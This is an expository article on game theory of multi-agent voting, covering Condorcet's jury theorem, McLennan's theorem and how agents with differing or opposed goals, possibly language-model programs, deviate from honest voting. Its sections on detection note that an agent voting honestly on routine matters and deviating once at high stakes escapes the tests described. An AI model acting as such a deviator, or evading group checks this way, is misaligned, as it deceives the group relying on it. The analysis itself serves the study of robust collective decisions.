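# Agents with different goals in multi-agent voting: when they deviate and how equilibrium fails

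## Voting among agents that share a goal

In a vote, a group of agents picks one option that applies to all of them. The agents may be jurors, shareholders, computers in a network or programs that run on language models. Game theorists study a vote by writing down what each agent wants and knows, then working out which ways of voting are stable, meaning that no agent would do better by voting differently. If all the agents want the same thing, at least one way of voting is both stable and best for the group. If one of them wants something else, the way of voting that is best for the group may no longer be stable, because that agent may gain by voting differently.

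Members of a group may vote differently because they disagree about how desirable the options are or because they know different things about the state of the world, a distinction made in Osborne's textbook chapter *Voting with asymmetric information* (2025). Jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent share a goal, but they may still split seven to five because each noticed different things during the trial.

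### The model

Most of the theory uses one small model, which Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* with a vote on a stricter pandemic policy. A group of agents chooses between Accept and Reject. The state of the world, which no agent can observe, is whether the virus is high-risk or low-risk. Accept is better if the risk is high, and Reject is better if it is low. All the agents know the prior, which is the probability of each state before any evidence comes in.

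Each agent then receives a private, imperfect signal, either high or low. High signals are more common in the high-risk state than in the low-risk state. Given the state, the signals are independent, so one agent getting a misleading signal does not make others more likely to get one. Every agent casts one vote, and Accept wins if its share of the votes reaches a threshold. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of agents, the option with more than half the votes wins.

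An agent's utility function assigns each combination of state and outcome a number that measures how much the agent wants that combination. *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting* (Han, 2026) splits this function into a part that depends only on which option wins and a part that also depends on the state. A group with a shared goal is the special case in which the state-independent part is zero and the state-dependent part is the same for every agent. The simplest shared utility function is 1 when the outcome matches the state and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that the group decides correctly, or group accuracy.

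A strategy is a rule for turning a signal into a vote. The rule may involve chance, so a strategy specifies the probability of voting Accept after a high signal and the probability of voting Accept after a low one. A strategy profile assigns a strategy to each agent. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In the basic model, agents cannot communicate between seeing their signals and voting.

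Informative voting and sincere voting are two simple strategies that come up constantly. An agent votes informatively if it votes for whichever option its own signal favours. It votes sincerely if it votes as if it were deciding alone, weighing the signal against the prior. These votes can differ when the prior is strong. For example, if the prior probability of high risk is only 0.1 and signals are right 70% of the time, an agent with a high signal should still think low risk more likely, so it votes Reject if it is sincere and Accept if it is informative. The two strategies coincide when both states are equally likely beforehand and every signal points towards the state that is likelier given that signal. They coincide in all the worked examples below.

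### Five agents and Condorcet's theorem

Take five agents, two equally likely states, and independent signals that are right with probability 0.7 in either state. All five want the outcome to match the state, all vote informatively, and the majority decides. The group is right if three, four or five of the signals are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

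If each agent is right 70% of the time and the agents' votes are independent, a majority of three agents is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five about 84%, a majority of eleven 92.2% and a majority of twenty-one 97.4%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. In Han's statement of the theorem, if the agents honestly reveal independent signals in their votes and each signal is more likely than not to be correct, the probability that the majority is right converges to one as the group grows.

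If all five agents drew on one common source, their signals would be right or wrong together, and the group would be right with probability 0.7, no better than one agent. Majority voting can also fail when signals are lopsided. Han and colleagues describe a case in which a recent jump in infections makes high signals common whatever the true risk. An agent sees a high signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. If everyone votes informatively, simple majority rule in a large group almost always yields Accept, including when the risk is low, because about 60% of the signals are still high.

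Agents that share a goal can fix this second problem without changing the rule. Suppose each agent votes Reject after every low signal and Accept after only 70% of its high signals. The expected share of Accept votes is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% if the risk is high and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% if it is low. The 50% threshold now lies between these shares, so a large group is almost always right. Han and colleagues prove that such an adjustment exists whenever high signals are more common in the high-risk state, however lopsided the signals are. Their proof starts from a strategy that ignores the signal and puts the expected Accept share exactly on the threshold. It then makes each agent slightly more likely to vote Accept after a high signal and slightly less likely to do so after a low one.

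### Why an agent should reason as if its vote were pivotal

Condorcet's theorem assumes that agents vote informatively, but whether they have reason to do so depends on when a vote affects the outcome. In the five-agent group, an agent's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, only if the other four split 2–2. If those four vote informatively, this happens with probability 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.265. In every other case the agent gets the same utility however it votes. A rational agent should therefore compare Accept and Reject on the assumption that the others have tied, taking into account what a tie would imply about the state.

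In the baseline, an agent learns nothing about the state from a tie among the other four. Signals are equally reliable in both states, so two high signals and two low ones cancel out, and the agent is left with its own signal, which is right with probability 0.7. The agent does best by following that signal. If it always voted for the same option, group accuracy would fall from 0.837 to 0.784, and if it voted against its signal, accuracy would fall to 0.731. Informative voting by all five agents is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

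The chance of being pivotal shrinks quickly as a group grows. In the same set-up, it is about 3% with 21 agents and about 1 in 77,000 with 101. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) gives the general rates: the probability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters when the expected result is a tie, and exponentially when one side is expected to lead. A small chance is a good reason to abstain if voting takes any time or effort, and in the standard model of turnout, only voters for whom it takes almost none vote in large elections. But the size of the chance doesn't affect which way to vote, because it scales the gain from a right vote and the loss from a wrong one equally.

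### When informative voting is not an equilibrium

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone is in general not a Nash equilibrium, even when all voters have the same preference. They pointed out that most earlier proofs of the jury theorem had assumed sincere voting. The assumption had looked harmless because voters with a common preference have no motive to mislead each other.

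In an example from Han and colleagues, an agent receives a high signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and with probability 0.4 if it is low. All agents want Accept in the high-risk state and Reject in the low-risk state. Suppose the group has five members and both states are equally likely. An agent deciding alone would follow its signal, because a high signal makes high risk 69% likely.

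Suppose that the other four vote informatively and tie. If the risk is high, nine agents in ten see a high signal, so a 2–2 split is rare, with probability 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.049. If the risk is low, the same split has probability 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.346. A tie is thus about seven times as likely under low risk. The agent's own high signal favours high risk by a factor of only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which is too little to outweigh the tie. Given both the tie and its own high signal, the probability of high risk is 24%, so the agent should vote Reject. It should also vote Reject after a low signal, so its best reply to four informative voters is to ignore its own signal.

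For a group of 2m + 1 agents the same calculation has a compact form. Let a be the probability of a high signal in the high-risk state and b the probability of a high signal in the low-risk state. If the others vote informatively and tie, the odds of high risk against low risk are

prior odds × (likelihood ratio of the agent's own signal) × [a(1 − a) / b(1 − b)]^m

Informative voting is an equilibrium if these odds are at least 1 after a high signal and at most 1 after a low signal. In the baseline, a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, so the bracket equals 1 and its exponent doesn't matter. If the bracket has any other value, its effect compounds as the group grows. Suppose the two states are equally likely and signals are right 75% of the time when the risk is high and 65% when it is low, a mild asymmetry. Informative voting is then an equilibrium in groups of up to seven agents, but not in groups of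 nine or more.

Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, describe sincere voting in the Austen-Smith and Banks model as a knife-edge case, because in large groups it is an equilibrium only if signals are equally accurate in both states. They doubt that this conclusion applies to real electorates, and they note that few empirical scholars of elections believe that people vote against their own information in large numbers, although many find it plausible for juries and committees. They attribute the result to the model's assumption that voters are uncertain about the state but not about each other. They add voters who are indifferent between the options and make the share of such voters unknown. A tie may then only mean that many indifferent people voted more or less at random, so it provides little information about the state. They prove that, with this change,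 there is a version of the model arbitrarily close to any given version that has a sincere equilibrium once the electorate is large enough. The result requires the indifferent voters to randomise at exactly the right rate, and it concerns large electorates, so it gives little reason to expect sincere voting in a committee of nine.

### McLennan's theorem

In the example with signals of 0.9 and 0.4, one agent stops voting informatively because it shares the group's goal, and every agent benefits. When all five agents vote informatively, the group is right with probability 0.837, almost exactly the baseline figure. When one of them always votes Reject instead, that probability rises to 0.884.

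McLennan (1998) generalised this observation in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*. If all agents have the same utility function, a strategy profile that maximises their expected utility is a Nash equilibrium.

Let U(Σ) be the expected utility that every agent gets from the strategy profile Σ. A profile is a finite list of probabilities and U varies continuously with them, so some profile Σ* maximizes U. If one agent could raise its expected utility by switching strategies while the others kept theirs, the resulting profile Σ′ would satisfy U(Σ′) > U(Σ*). This contradicts the choice of Σ*, so Σ* is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies when several agents switch at once, so Σ* is also a strong equilibrium, a profile from which no group of agents gains by changing strategy together.

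Condorcet's theorem therefore still holds in some equilibrium whenever informative voting would make the group accurate. Informative voting may not be an equilibrium itself, but the best profile is, and it makes the group at least as accurate. McLennan concludes that "naïve" jury theorems "automatically have 'sophisticated' versions as corollaries". The argument does not require independent signals. In *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, Peleg and Zamir (2010) apply it to juries whose members' evidence may be correlated in any way. They show that if the theorem holds when each juror uses some fixed strategy, the same for every jury size, then it also holds in some equilibrium.

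These equilibria can look odd. The table lists several ways the five agents might vote in the 0.9 and 0.4 example, with the probability of a right decision in each state.

| How the agents vote | High risk | Low risk | Average | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five informatively | 0.991 | 0.683 | 0.837 | No |
| Four informatively, one always Reject | 0.948 | 0.821 | 0.884 | Yes |
| Three informatively, two always Reject | 0.729 | 0.936 | 0.833 | No |
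| All five Reject after a low signal, Accept after 90% of high signals | 0.950 | 0.749 | 0.849 | Yes |
| All five informatively, with four votes needed for Accept | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.916 | Yes |

Under simple majority rule, the best profile has four agents vote according to their signals and one always vote Reject. Accept then wins only if at least three of those four see a high signal, which is a stricter test than three out of five. The profile is stable because each of the four still does best by following its signal.

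The agents do have to settle who always votes Reject. If they are identical and cannot assign roles, they need a profile in which all use the same strategy. McLennan shows that a symmetric game also has equilibria of this kind, and the reason is close to the main proof. If one agent could gain by switching away from the best symmetric profile, then a small shift by all of them towards that agent's new strategy would raise U, because the gains add up to a first approximation. The original profile would then not be the best symmetric one. In the example, this equilibrium is the fourth row of the table, in which each agent disregards about one high signal in ten. It gives 0.849, compared with 0.884 when the agents can assign roles.

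The last row shows that changing the voting rule is a simpler remedy. Informative voting fails here because a simple majority accepts with three high signals out of five, while the evidence justifies Accept only with at least four. If the rule requires four votes, an agent is pivotal when its colleagues have split 3–1 for Accept, so its own signal should decide its vote. Informative voting then becomes an equilibrium, and the group is as accurate as a single judge with all five signals. Han and colleagues find the same dependence in large groups, where informative voting leads to the right decision only if the threshold is unbiased relative to the signals. The threshold for a vote among agents with a common goal should therefore suit the evidence. A simple majority does so only when signals are about equally reliable in both states.

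### Bad equilibria with a shared goal

McLennan's theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will play it, and shared-goal games also have bad equilibria. In the baseline with signals of accuracy 0.7, suppose that all five agents vote Accept whatever they see. If one agent changes its vote, Accept still wins 4–1. No agent gains by switching alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium, even though the group is right only half of the time. If two agents voted informatively, the other three Accept votes would still be a majority. If three did, group accuracy would rise to 0.658, so the profile is not a strong Nash equilibrium.

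Pivotal reasoning can lead a group into such a trap. In the 0.9 and 0.4 example, the best reply to four informative voters is always to vote Reject. If all five agents reach this conclusion and act on it simultaneously, they all vote Reject regardless of the evidence. Group accuracy then drops from 0.837 to 0.5, and no single agent can raise it by changing its own vote. The calculation was correct for one agent, assuming the other four kept voting informatively. Agents that reason identically have particular reason to check that assumption.

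Economists often respond to multiple equilibria by selecting the one that seems most natural. Han and colleagues object that it is often unclear which one that is, and that agents may not agree on it even if it exists. When agents share a goal, this is only a coordination problem. They all prefer the same strategy profile, so announcing who should do what before the signals arrive is enough, because no agent has a reason to disregard the announcement.

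### The premise that a different utility function removes

McLennan's proof would still work with ten options instead of two, with another voting rule, or with correlated or biased signals. But it requires that an agent who considers switching measure its gain by U, the same quantity that Σ* maximises.

Suppose that one agent, i, has a different utility function, with expected utility U_i. The others still want the group to be right, and Σ* is still the best profile for them. If agent i can gain by leaving Σ*, then the resulting profile Σ′ satisfies U_i(Σ′) > U_i(Σ*). But U(Σ′) can still be lower than U(Σ*), so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. Σ* may still be an equilibrium if agent i's preferences are close enough to the others' or if its vote is never pivotal where they differ, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

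## When a different utility function makes deviation rational

An agent with its own utility function can use the same pivotal reasoning as an honest one, comparing the two options only in the case where the others tie. Suppose that agent i has seen signal s and that all the others vote honestly. For each state, let Δ be the agent's utility if Accept wins minus its utility if Reject wins, and let π be the probability that its vote is pivotal. Its expected gain from voting Accept rather than Reject is then

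G(s) = P(high | s) × π(high) × Δ(high) + P(low | s) × π(low) × Δ(low)

If nobody punishes deviation, the agent votes Accept when G(s) is positive and Reject when it is negative. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) derives the same expression for a juror choosing between convicting and acquitting. The paper assumes that all jurors share one goal and leaves misaligned preferences to later work. But each juror's expression contains only that juror's payoffs, so it also holds for a juror whose goal differs from the others'.

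Some groups do punish deviation. Let c be the chance that the group detects a deviation and F the sanction, measured in the agent's own utility. The agent deviates if the sign of G(s) opposes the honest vote and the size of G(s) exceeds c × F.

In the five-agent baseline, the states are equally likely and signals are right 70% of the time. If one agent gets utility 1 when the group decides wrongly and 0 when it decides rightly, its expected gain from voting Accept rather than Reject after a high signal is 0.265 × (0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1) = −0.106. The agent therefore votes Reject instead of the honest Accept, unless the expected sanction for deviating exceeds 0.106. If the group catches only one deviation in ten, the sanction has to exceed 1.06, which is more than the agent gains when a right decision turns into a wrong one.

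Catching even one in ten may be hard. Signals are private and honest agents often vote for the wrong option too, so dissent is weak evidence of bad faith. Five honest agents in the baseline are unanimous only 17% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that twenty independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, split with at least two on each side about 61% of the time, although their majority is almost never wrong.

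A group that votes repeatedly and openly can better detect deviating agents. If it later learns the right answers, it can flag any agent that voted correctly fewer than eight times in fifteen. This rule catches 95% of agents that always vote against their signals and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. An agent that always votes for the same option is easier to detect, because an honest agent has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of voting Accept ten times in a row. Neither test catches an agent that votes honestly on routine matters and deviates once, when the stakes are high.

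### Differences that leave the vote unchanged

If an agent's utility function is the shared one multiplied by a positive number, G(s) is multiplied by the same number and keeps its sign. Adding the same amount to the utility of both options has no effect on G(s), even if the amount varies by state, because Δ compares the two options within one state. An agent that cares ten times as much as its colleagues about getting the decision right, or that suffers whenever the risk is high, whatever the group does, therefore votes as they do. Scale matters only when the agent weighs a sanction against the gain. Deterring an agent that wants the wrong decision ten times as strongly takes a sanction ten times as large.

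An agent may also disagree about which mistake is worse. Let a wrong Accept cost it q and a wrong Reject cost it 1 − q, with right decisions costing nothing. It then wants Accept only if the probability of high risk exceeds q. The honest agents have a q of 0.5. In the baseline a tie among the others is equally likely in both states, so the formula reduces to

G(s) = 0.265 × (P(high | s) − q)

The probability of high risk is 0.7 after a high signal and 0.3 after a low one. For any q between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent therefore votes Accept after a high signal and Reject after a low signal, as an honest agent would. At q = 0.7, it considers a wrong Accept 2.3 times as bad as a wrong Reject. The range is the same for any odd group size.

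The range moves when the signals are lopsided. In the example with signals of 0.9 and 0.4 and a rule that requires four votes for Accept, an agent votes informatively for any q between 0.24 and 0.81.

The tolerance depends on signals being coarse. In Duggan and Martinelli's model, evidence can have any strength, and each juror votes to convict if their evidence is stronger than some cutoff. If the likelihood of guilt rises strictly with the signal, only a juror exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so any change in q moves the cutoff and changes some votes. A small change still does little damage, because it affects only votes where the evidence, including the fact that the vote is pivotal, was almost balanced.

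A more general bound covers differences of any form. Suppose that agent i's utility differs from the shared utility by at most d for every outcome in every state. Expected utilities are averages over outcomes and states, so they also differ by at most d for every strategy profile. Let Σ* be the profile that is best for the group, and let Σ′ be the profile after agent i changes its strategy. Then

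U_i(Σ′) ≤ U(Σ′) + d

U(Σ′) ≤ U(Σ*)

U(Σ*) ≤ U_i(Σ*) + d

The middle line holds by the choice of Σ*, as in McLennan's proof. Together these lines give U_i(Σ′) ≤ U_i(Σ*) + 2d, so the agent gains at most 2d by deviating, and an expected penalty of 2d is always enough to deter it.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove a more general version of this result. If the utilities in two games differ by at most ε everywhere, every equilibrium of one is a 2ε-equilibrium of the other, meaning no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating. They use this to show that an analyst can approximate a game's equilibria from utilities estimated with a noisy simulator. They also point out that a small change in utilities can create or destroy an exact equilibrium, so the guarantee covers only approximate ones.

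The same inequalities limit the harm to the group. If agent i gains by moving from Σ* to Σ′, then U(Σ′) ≥ U_i(Σ′) − d > U_i(Σ*) − d ≥ U(Σ*) − 2d. So a rational agent whose utility is within d of the shared one can reduce the others' utility only by less than 2d when it deviates alone.

In many votes the gain from deviating is much smaller than 2d. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a pivotal agent in the baseline that votes against its signal loses 0.4 of shared utility on average, because the decision is then right 30% of the time instead of 70%. Its private preferences can add back at most 2d. Deviation is therefore not rational unless d exceeds 0.2, and for a larger d the gain is at most 0.265 × (2d − 0.4). With d = 0.3 this is 0.053, while the general bound of 2d is 0.6. The gain reaches the general bound if a single agent decides alone, the two options are equally good for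 the group, and the agent values one of them d more than the group does and the other d less.

Without sanctions, rescaling a utility function doesn't change behaviour, so d is informative only when the two functions are on the scale that makes them most alike. Otherwise, an agent that differs only in caring ten times as much would appear to have a very different utility function.

### A shifted threshold, a partisan and a wish for the wrong answer

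Honest agents gain from Accept if the risk is high and lose from it if the risk is low, so their Δ(high) is positive and their Δ(low) is negative. If we ignore agents that are indifferent in either state, another agent can differ from honest agents in three ways.

The agent's Δs may have the same signs as the other agents' but different proportions. It then wants Accept in the high-risk state and Reject in the low-risk state, as they do, but has a shifted threshold and requires more or less evidence. In a worked example by Han and colleagues, agents whose preferred option depends on the state gain 2 from Accept if the risk is high and lose 6 from it if the risk is low, so they want Accept only if high risk is more than 75% likely. In the baseline, one such agent would always vote Reject, because even a high signal leaves the probability at 70%. Two independent high signals would raise it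 to 84%, and the agent would switch to Accept.

If both Δs have the same sign, the agent is a partisan and wants the same option whatever the true state. Han and colleagues include partisans on both sides. One type gains 6 from Accept under high risk and 2 under low risk, and the other loses 2 under high risk and 7 under low risk. No evidence changes a partisan's vote, and a partisan can't do better than vote for its favourite, however the others vote.

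The remaining possibility is that both signs are reversed. This agent wants Reject when the risk is high and Accept when it is low, the opposite of what honest agents want. An example is a competitor that profits from the group's mistakes. Most of the theory leaves such agents out. Han and colleagues assume that every agent values Accept more when the risk is high than when it is low. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) describes the usual groups in models of coalitions as two with fixed preferences and a third that wants whatever the truth supports. Guarantees for such electorates may not hold when a member wants the wrong answer.

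A penalty that deters an opposed agent may also be too small to deter a partisan. A partisan that values Accept at 1 in both states gains 0.265 by voting for it after a low signal, since it wants Accept in either state. An opposed agent with equally large stakes gains only 0.106 by voting against its signal, because the signal is wrong 30% of the time and its vote then helps the group.

### How much harm one vote does

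In the baseline the other four agents settle the matter correctly by themselves if at least three of them are right, which happens with probability 0.652. If they tie, with probability 0.265, the fifth agent decides. Let r be the probability that this agent votes for the right option. Then

group accuracy = 0.652 + 0.265 × r

An honest agent has an r of 0.7, so a group of five honest agents has an accuracy of 0.837. If one agent inverts its own signal, its r is 0.3 and the group's accuracy drops to 0.731. If that agent instead knows the true state and votes against it, r is 0 and accuracy falls to 0.652, below the 0.7 of one honest agent deciding alone. The table applies the formula to each kind of preference.

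| Preference of the fifth agent | Δ(high), Δ(low) | Its vote | Group accuracy | Accuracy if it knows the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1, −1 | With its signal | 0.837 | 0.916 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | +0.4, −0.6 | With its signal | 0.837 | 0.916 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | +2, −6 | Always Reject | 0.784 | 0.916 |
| Partisan for Accept | +6, +2 | Always Accept | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Opposed | −1, +1 | Against its signal | 0.731 | 0.652 |

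The last column shows that the effect of better information depends on how an agent's goals differ from the group's. Better information makes an agent with a shifted threshold very useful to the group, does not change a partisan's vote, and makes an opposed agent more dangerous.

If one partisan always votes Accept, the group is right with probability 0.916 when the risk is high but only 0.652 when it is low, for an average of 0.784. This average understates the harm to a group that fears a wrong Accept more than a wrong Reject.

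A group that excludes the fifth agent and breaks ties with a coin flip is right with probability 0.784. Excluding an agent therefore helps if its vote is right less than half the time. It makes no difference if the agent is a partisan, and it discards useful information if the agent is honest.

In larger groups, the pivotal probability falls, and the harm falls with it. The next table gives the probability of a wrong decision with the baseline signals unchanged.

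| Agents | Probability of being pivotal | All honest | One inverts its signal | One knows the truth and votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.265 | 16.3% | 26.9% | 34.8% |
| 11 | 0.103 | 7.8% | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| 21 | 0.031 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 101 | 0.000013 | 0.0013% | 0.0018% | 0.0022% |

For a group of 2m + 1 agents, the probability that one agent's vote is pivotal is the number of ways to split the other 2m votes evenly, multiplied by 0.21 to the power m. Each added pair of agents multiplies the number of ways by less than four and the power term by 0.21, so the probability falls by at least 16%.

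As the group grows, the harm shrinks much more in absolute than in relative terms. An informed deviator more than doubles the risk of error in a group of five and still raises it by about 70% in a group of 101. That absolute increase is negligible if the larger group makes one decision, but it may matter if the group makes millions of decisions or chose its size to meet a strict limit on errors.

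The motive to deviate weakens at the same rate. An opposed agent's gain from voting against its signal falls from 0.106 in a group of five to 0.041 in a group of eleven, and to about 0.000005 in a group of 101. In the largest group, almost any expected penalty would deter it. For the same reason, a very small outside payment would be enough to change an honest agent's vote.

### Close votes

The figures in the table fall steeply because the honest agents usually produce a clear majority. If they are nearly as likely to vote one way as the other, ties remain common. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) describes Penrose's measure of voting power as the probability that a vote is decisive when everyone else votes at random. This probability is 0.375 for five agents, 0.246 for eleven and still 0.080 for 101, about six thousand times the baseline figure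 for 101 agents.

A group's best strategy can produce close votes. In the earlier example with lopsided signals, honest agents adjust their votes so that the expected share of Accept votes is 56% or 42%, depending on whether the risk is high or low. Because both shares are near the 50% threshold, one agent in a group of 101 is pivotal 3.9% of the time if the risk is high and 2.2% if it is low. The adjustment makes the group more accurate, but it also leaves a deviator with considerable influence, even in a large group.

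### Correlated errors

The group-size table also assumes that honest agents err independently given the state. Correlation between their errors can raise or lower the pivotal probability, depending on its source. Two cases show how large the difference can be, even though both have an average accuracy of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.19 between any two honest agents.

In the first case, all honest agents rely on one shared source for 19% of questions and have independent signals for the rest. They all vote the same way when they use the shared source, so the pivotal probability is 19% lower than in the baseline at every group size. This probability is 0.21 with five agents and about 0.00001 with 101.

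In the second case the questions vary in difficulty. Each agent is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 50% of the time on the hard half, and the agents can't tell which kind they face. With five agents the pivotal probability is again 0.21. With 101 agents it is 0.040, nearly four thousand times as high as in the first case, and practically all of the ties come from hard questions.

The pairwise correlation therefore isn't enough to predict how much one deviator matters or how accurate the honest group is. With 101 agents, accuracy is about 0.94 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that Ladha's work on correlated votes in the early 1990s showed that majority accuracy can vary widely even when the pairwise correlations are the same.

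A deviator's knowledge matters more when questions vary in difficulty. In a group of 101 agents, one that knows the truth and votes against it lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.73. An agent that inverts its own signal does almost no harm, because its vote can change the outcome only on hard questions, where its signal is right only half the time.

Varying difficulty also narrows the range of thresholds that leave an agent's vote unchanged. If the other agents tie, the question is probably hard, so the agent should trust its own signal less. In a group of five, an agent's signal is right only 55% of the time when the others tie. The agent then votes honestly only if its q is between about 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 in the baseline. In a group of 101, almost any q other than 0.5 makes the agent ignore its signal. Disagreement about which error is worse can therefore cause agents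 to deviate when their signals are sometimes worthless, even if it would be harmless with steady signals.

Measurements suggest that language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the relation between two sentences, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine voters with that correlation carry as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas a simulation with independent votes predicted about 94%. All nine models were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51.

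When all nine models agree with the correct label or all nine miss it, changing one vote would usually not change the result. The many such items fit the shared-source case better than the varying-difficulty case, and Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to difficulty. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and items that are hard for models may not be hard for people. The panel also contained no deviator, so a deviator's pivotal probability on the remaining items is unknown. Sasahara and colleagues found that splits were rarer in their simulated correlated panels than under independence, but they caution that positive correlation alone does not imply rarer splits.

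With fewer ties, one hostile vote does less harm, but the group has already lost most of the accuracy a large panel was supposed to provide. A deviator may also have influence beyond its vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) discusses a standard model of dependent voting in which an opinion leader outside the group sways individual voters. If a deviator that knows the truth controls the shared source in the first case, it can make every other agent vote wrongly on 19% of the questions, so group accuracy can't rise above 0.81 however many agents vote.

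### High quorums

A rule that demands more than a simple majority for Accept changes both the size and the direction of one agent's power. Under unanimity, an agent is pivotal only when all the others vote Accept, which rarely happens in a large group if they vote informatively. But honest agents have good reason not to vote informatively. An agent with a low signal should reason that if its vote matters, everyone else has voted Accept, which would be strong evidence of high risk. It therefore sometimes votes Accept against its own signal. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that such reasoning can make a unanimous jury likely to commit both kinds of error, and that the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may increase with the size of the jury.

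In the baseline with a unanimity rule, the best strategy that all five agents can share is to vote Accept after every high signal and after 58% of low ones. With 101 agents, they vote Accept after 98% of low signals. The probability that a given agent is pivotal, averaged over the two states, falls only from 0.42 with five agents to 0.38 with 101, whereas under simple majority rule it falls from 0.265 to 0.000013.

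An agent that always votes Reject blocks Accept in every case, so the group is correct half of the time. If this agent didn't deviate, accuracy would be 0.667 in a group of five and 0.652 in a group of 101, so the deviation does nearly as much harm in the large group as in the small one. An agent that always votes Accept does no harm, because honest agents under this rule are already indifferent between the two votes after a low signal.

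Unanimity is a special case even among high quorums. Duggan and Martinelli prove that, for jurors with a common goal, the probability of a mistaken verdict goes to zero as the jury grows under any non-unanimous rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes to convict. Gerardi (2000), in *Jury Verdicts and Preference Diversity*, finds that when jurors are uncertain about each other's preferences, large juries almost always decide correctly under non-unanimous rules but almost never convict under unanimity. A larger jury is also more likely to contain a juror who will always block. If one juror in a hundred would, a jury of twelve has at least one 11% of the time, and a group of 101 has at least one 64% of the time.

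## How honest voters respond to partisan and opposed voters

When honest agents know that some agents will deviate, their best strategy can change, because the deviators' votes alter what a tie implies about the state. Suppose two agents are certain to vote Accept, so only the other agents' votes carry evidence about the state. If the vote is tied, most of those agents must have voted Reject.

### Cancelling two partisans

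Suppose a group of seven has two partisans for Accept and five honest agents. The states are equally likely, signals are right with probability 0.7, and the option with at least four votes wins. The honest agents know how many partisans there are and which option they favour.

Accept needs only two of the five honest agents' votes, while Reject needs four. If all five follow their signals, the group is right with probability 0.969 when the risk is high and 0.528 when it is low, for an average of 0.749.

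An honest agent in this group is pivotal if the other six votes split 3–3. Two of the three Accept votes then come from the partisans, so if the other four honest agents follow their signals, one must have seen a high signal and three a low one. This happens with probability 0.076 if the risk is high and 0.412 if it is low. A tie is therefore 5.4 times as likely when the risk is low, while a high signal is only 2.3 times as likely when the risk is high. For a pivotal agent with a high signal, the probability of high risk is just 30%, so the agent should vote Reject whatever its signal. It is therefore not an equilibrium for all five honest agents to follow their signals. If one of them switches to always voting Reject, accuracy rises from 0.749 to 0.784.

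| How the five honest agents vote | High risk | Low risk | Average | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their signals | 0.969 | 0.528 | 0.749 | No |
| Four follow their signals, one always Reject | 0.916 | 0.652 | 0.784 | Yes |
| Three follow their signals, two always Reject | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.784 | Yes |
| All Reject after a low signal, Accept after 82% of high signals | 0.888 | 0.644 | 0.766 | Yes |
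| All always Reject | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | Yes |
| All follow their signals, with five votes needed for Accept | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 | Yes |

The group's average accuracy is the same whether one or two honest agents always vote Reject, but with two it is equally reliable in both states. Those two votes exactly cancel the partisans' votes and leave the decision to the other three agents, who are right 78.4% of the time. For each partisan, the group loses two signals, the partisan's own and that of the honest agent who cancels its vote. Seven honest agents would be right 87.4% of the time.

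If we hold the partisans' votes fixed, McLennan's theorem still applies to the five honest agents, so their best profile is an equilibrium among them. It is also an equilibrium among all seven agents, because the partisans have no reason to change their votes.

As in a group without partisans, the agents have to coordinate, or all five may switch to Reject at once. If they cannot assign roles, each can ignore a high signal about one time in five, which gives an accuracy of 0.766.

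Raising the threshold for Accept from four votes to five works better than either. The partisans supply two of those votes, so Accept wins only if a majority of the honest agents vote for it. All five honest agents can then follow their signals, and accuracy is 0.837, the same as if the group had excluded the partisans.

Both remedies depend on correct beliefs about who is a partisan. If the two suspects are honest and follow their signals, but two other agents always vote Reject to cancel them, accuracy is 0.749, because the Reject votes bias the result when there are no partisan votes to offset. Raising the threshold by mistake does less damage, with accuracy at 0.809. Cancelling also makes deviators harder to detect, since an honest agent that always votes Reject looks the same as a partisan for Reject.

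Cancelling the partisans' votes improves accuracy less in larger groups. With 21 honest agents and two partisans, accuracy is 0.962 if all the honest agents follow their signals and 0.967 if two of them cancel the partisans.

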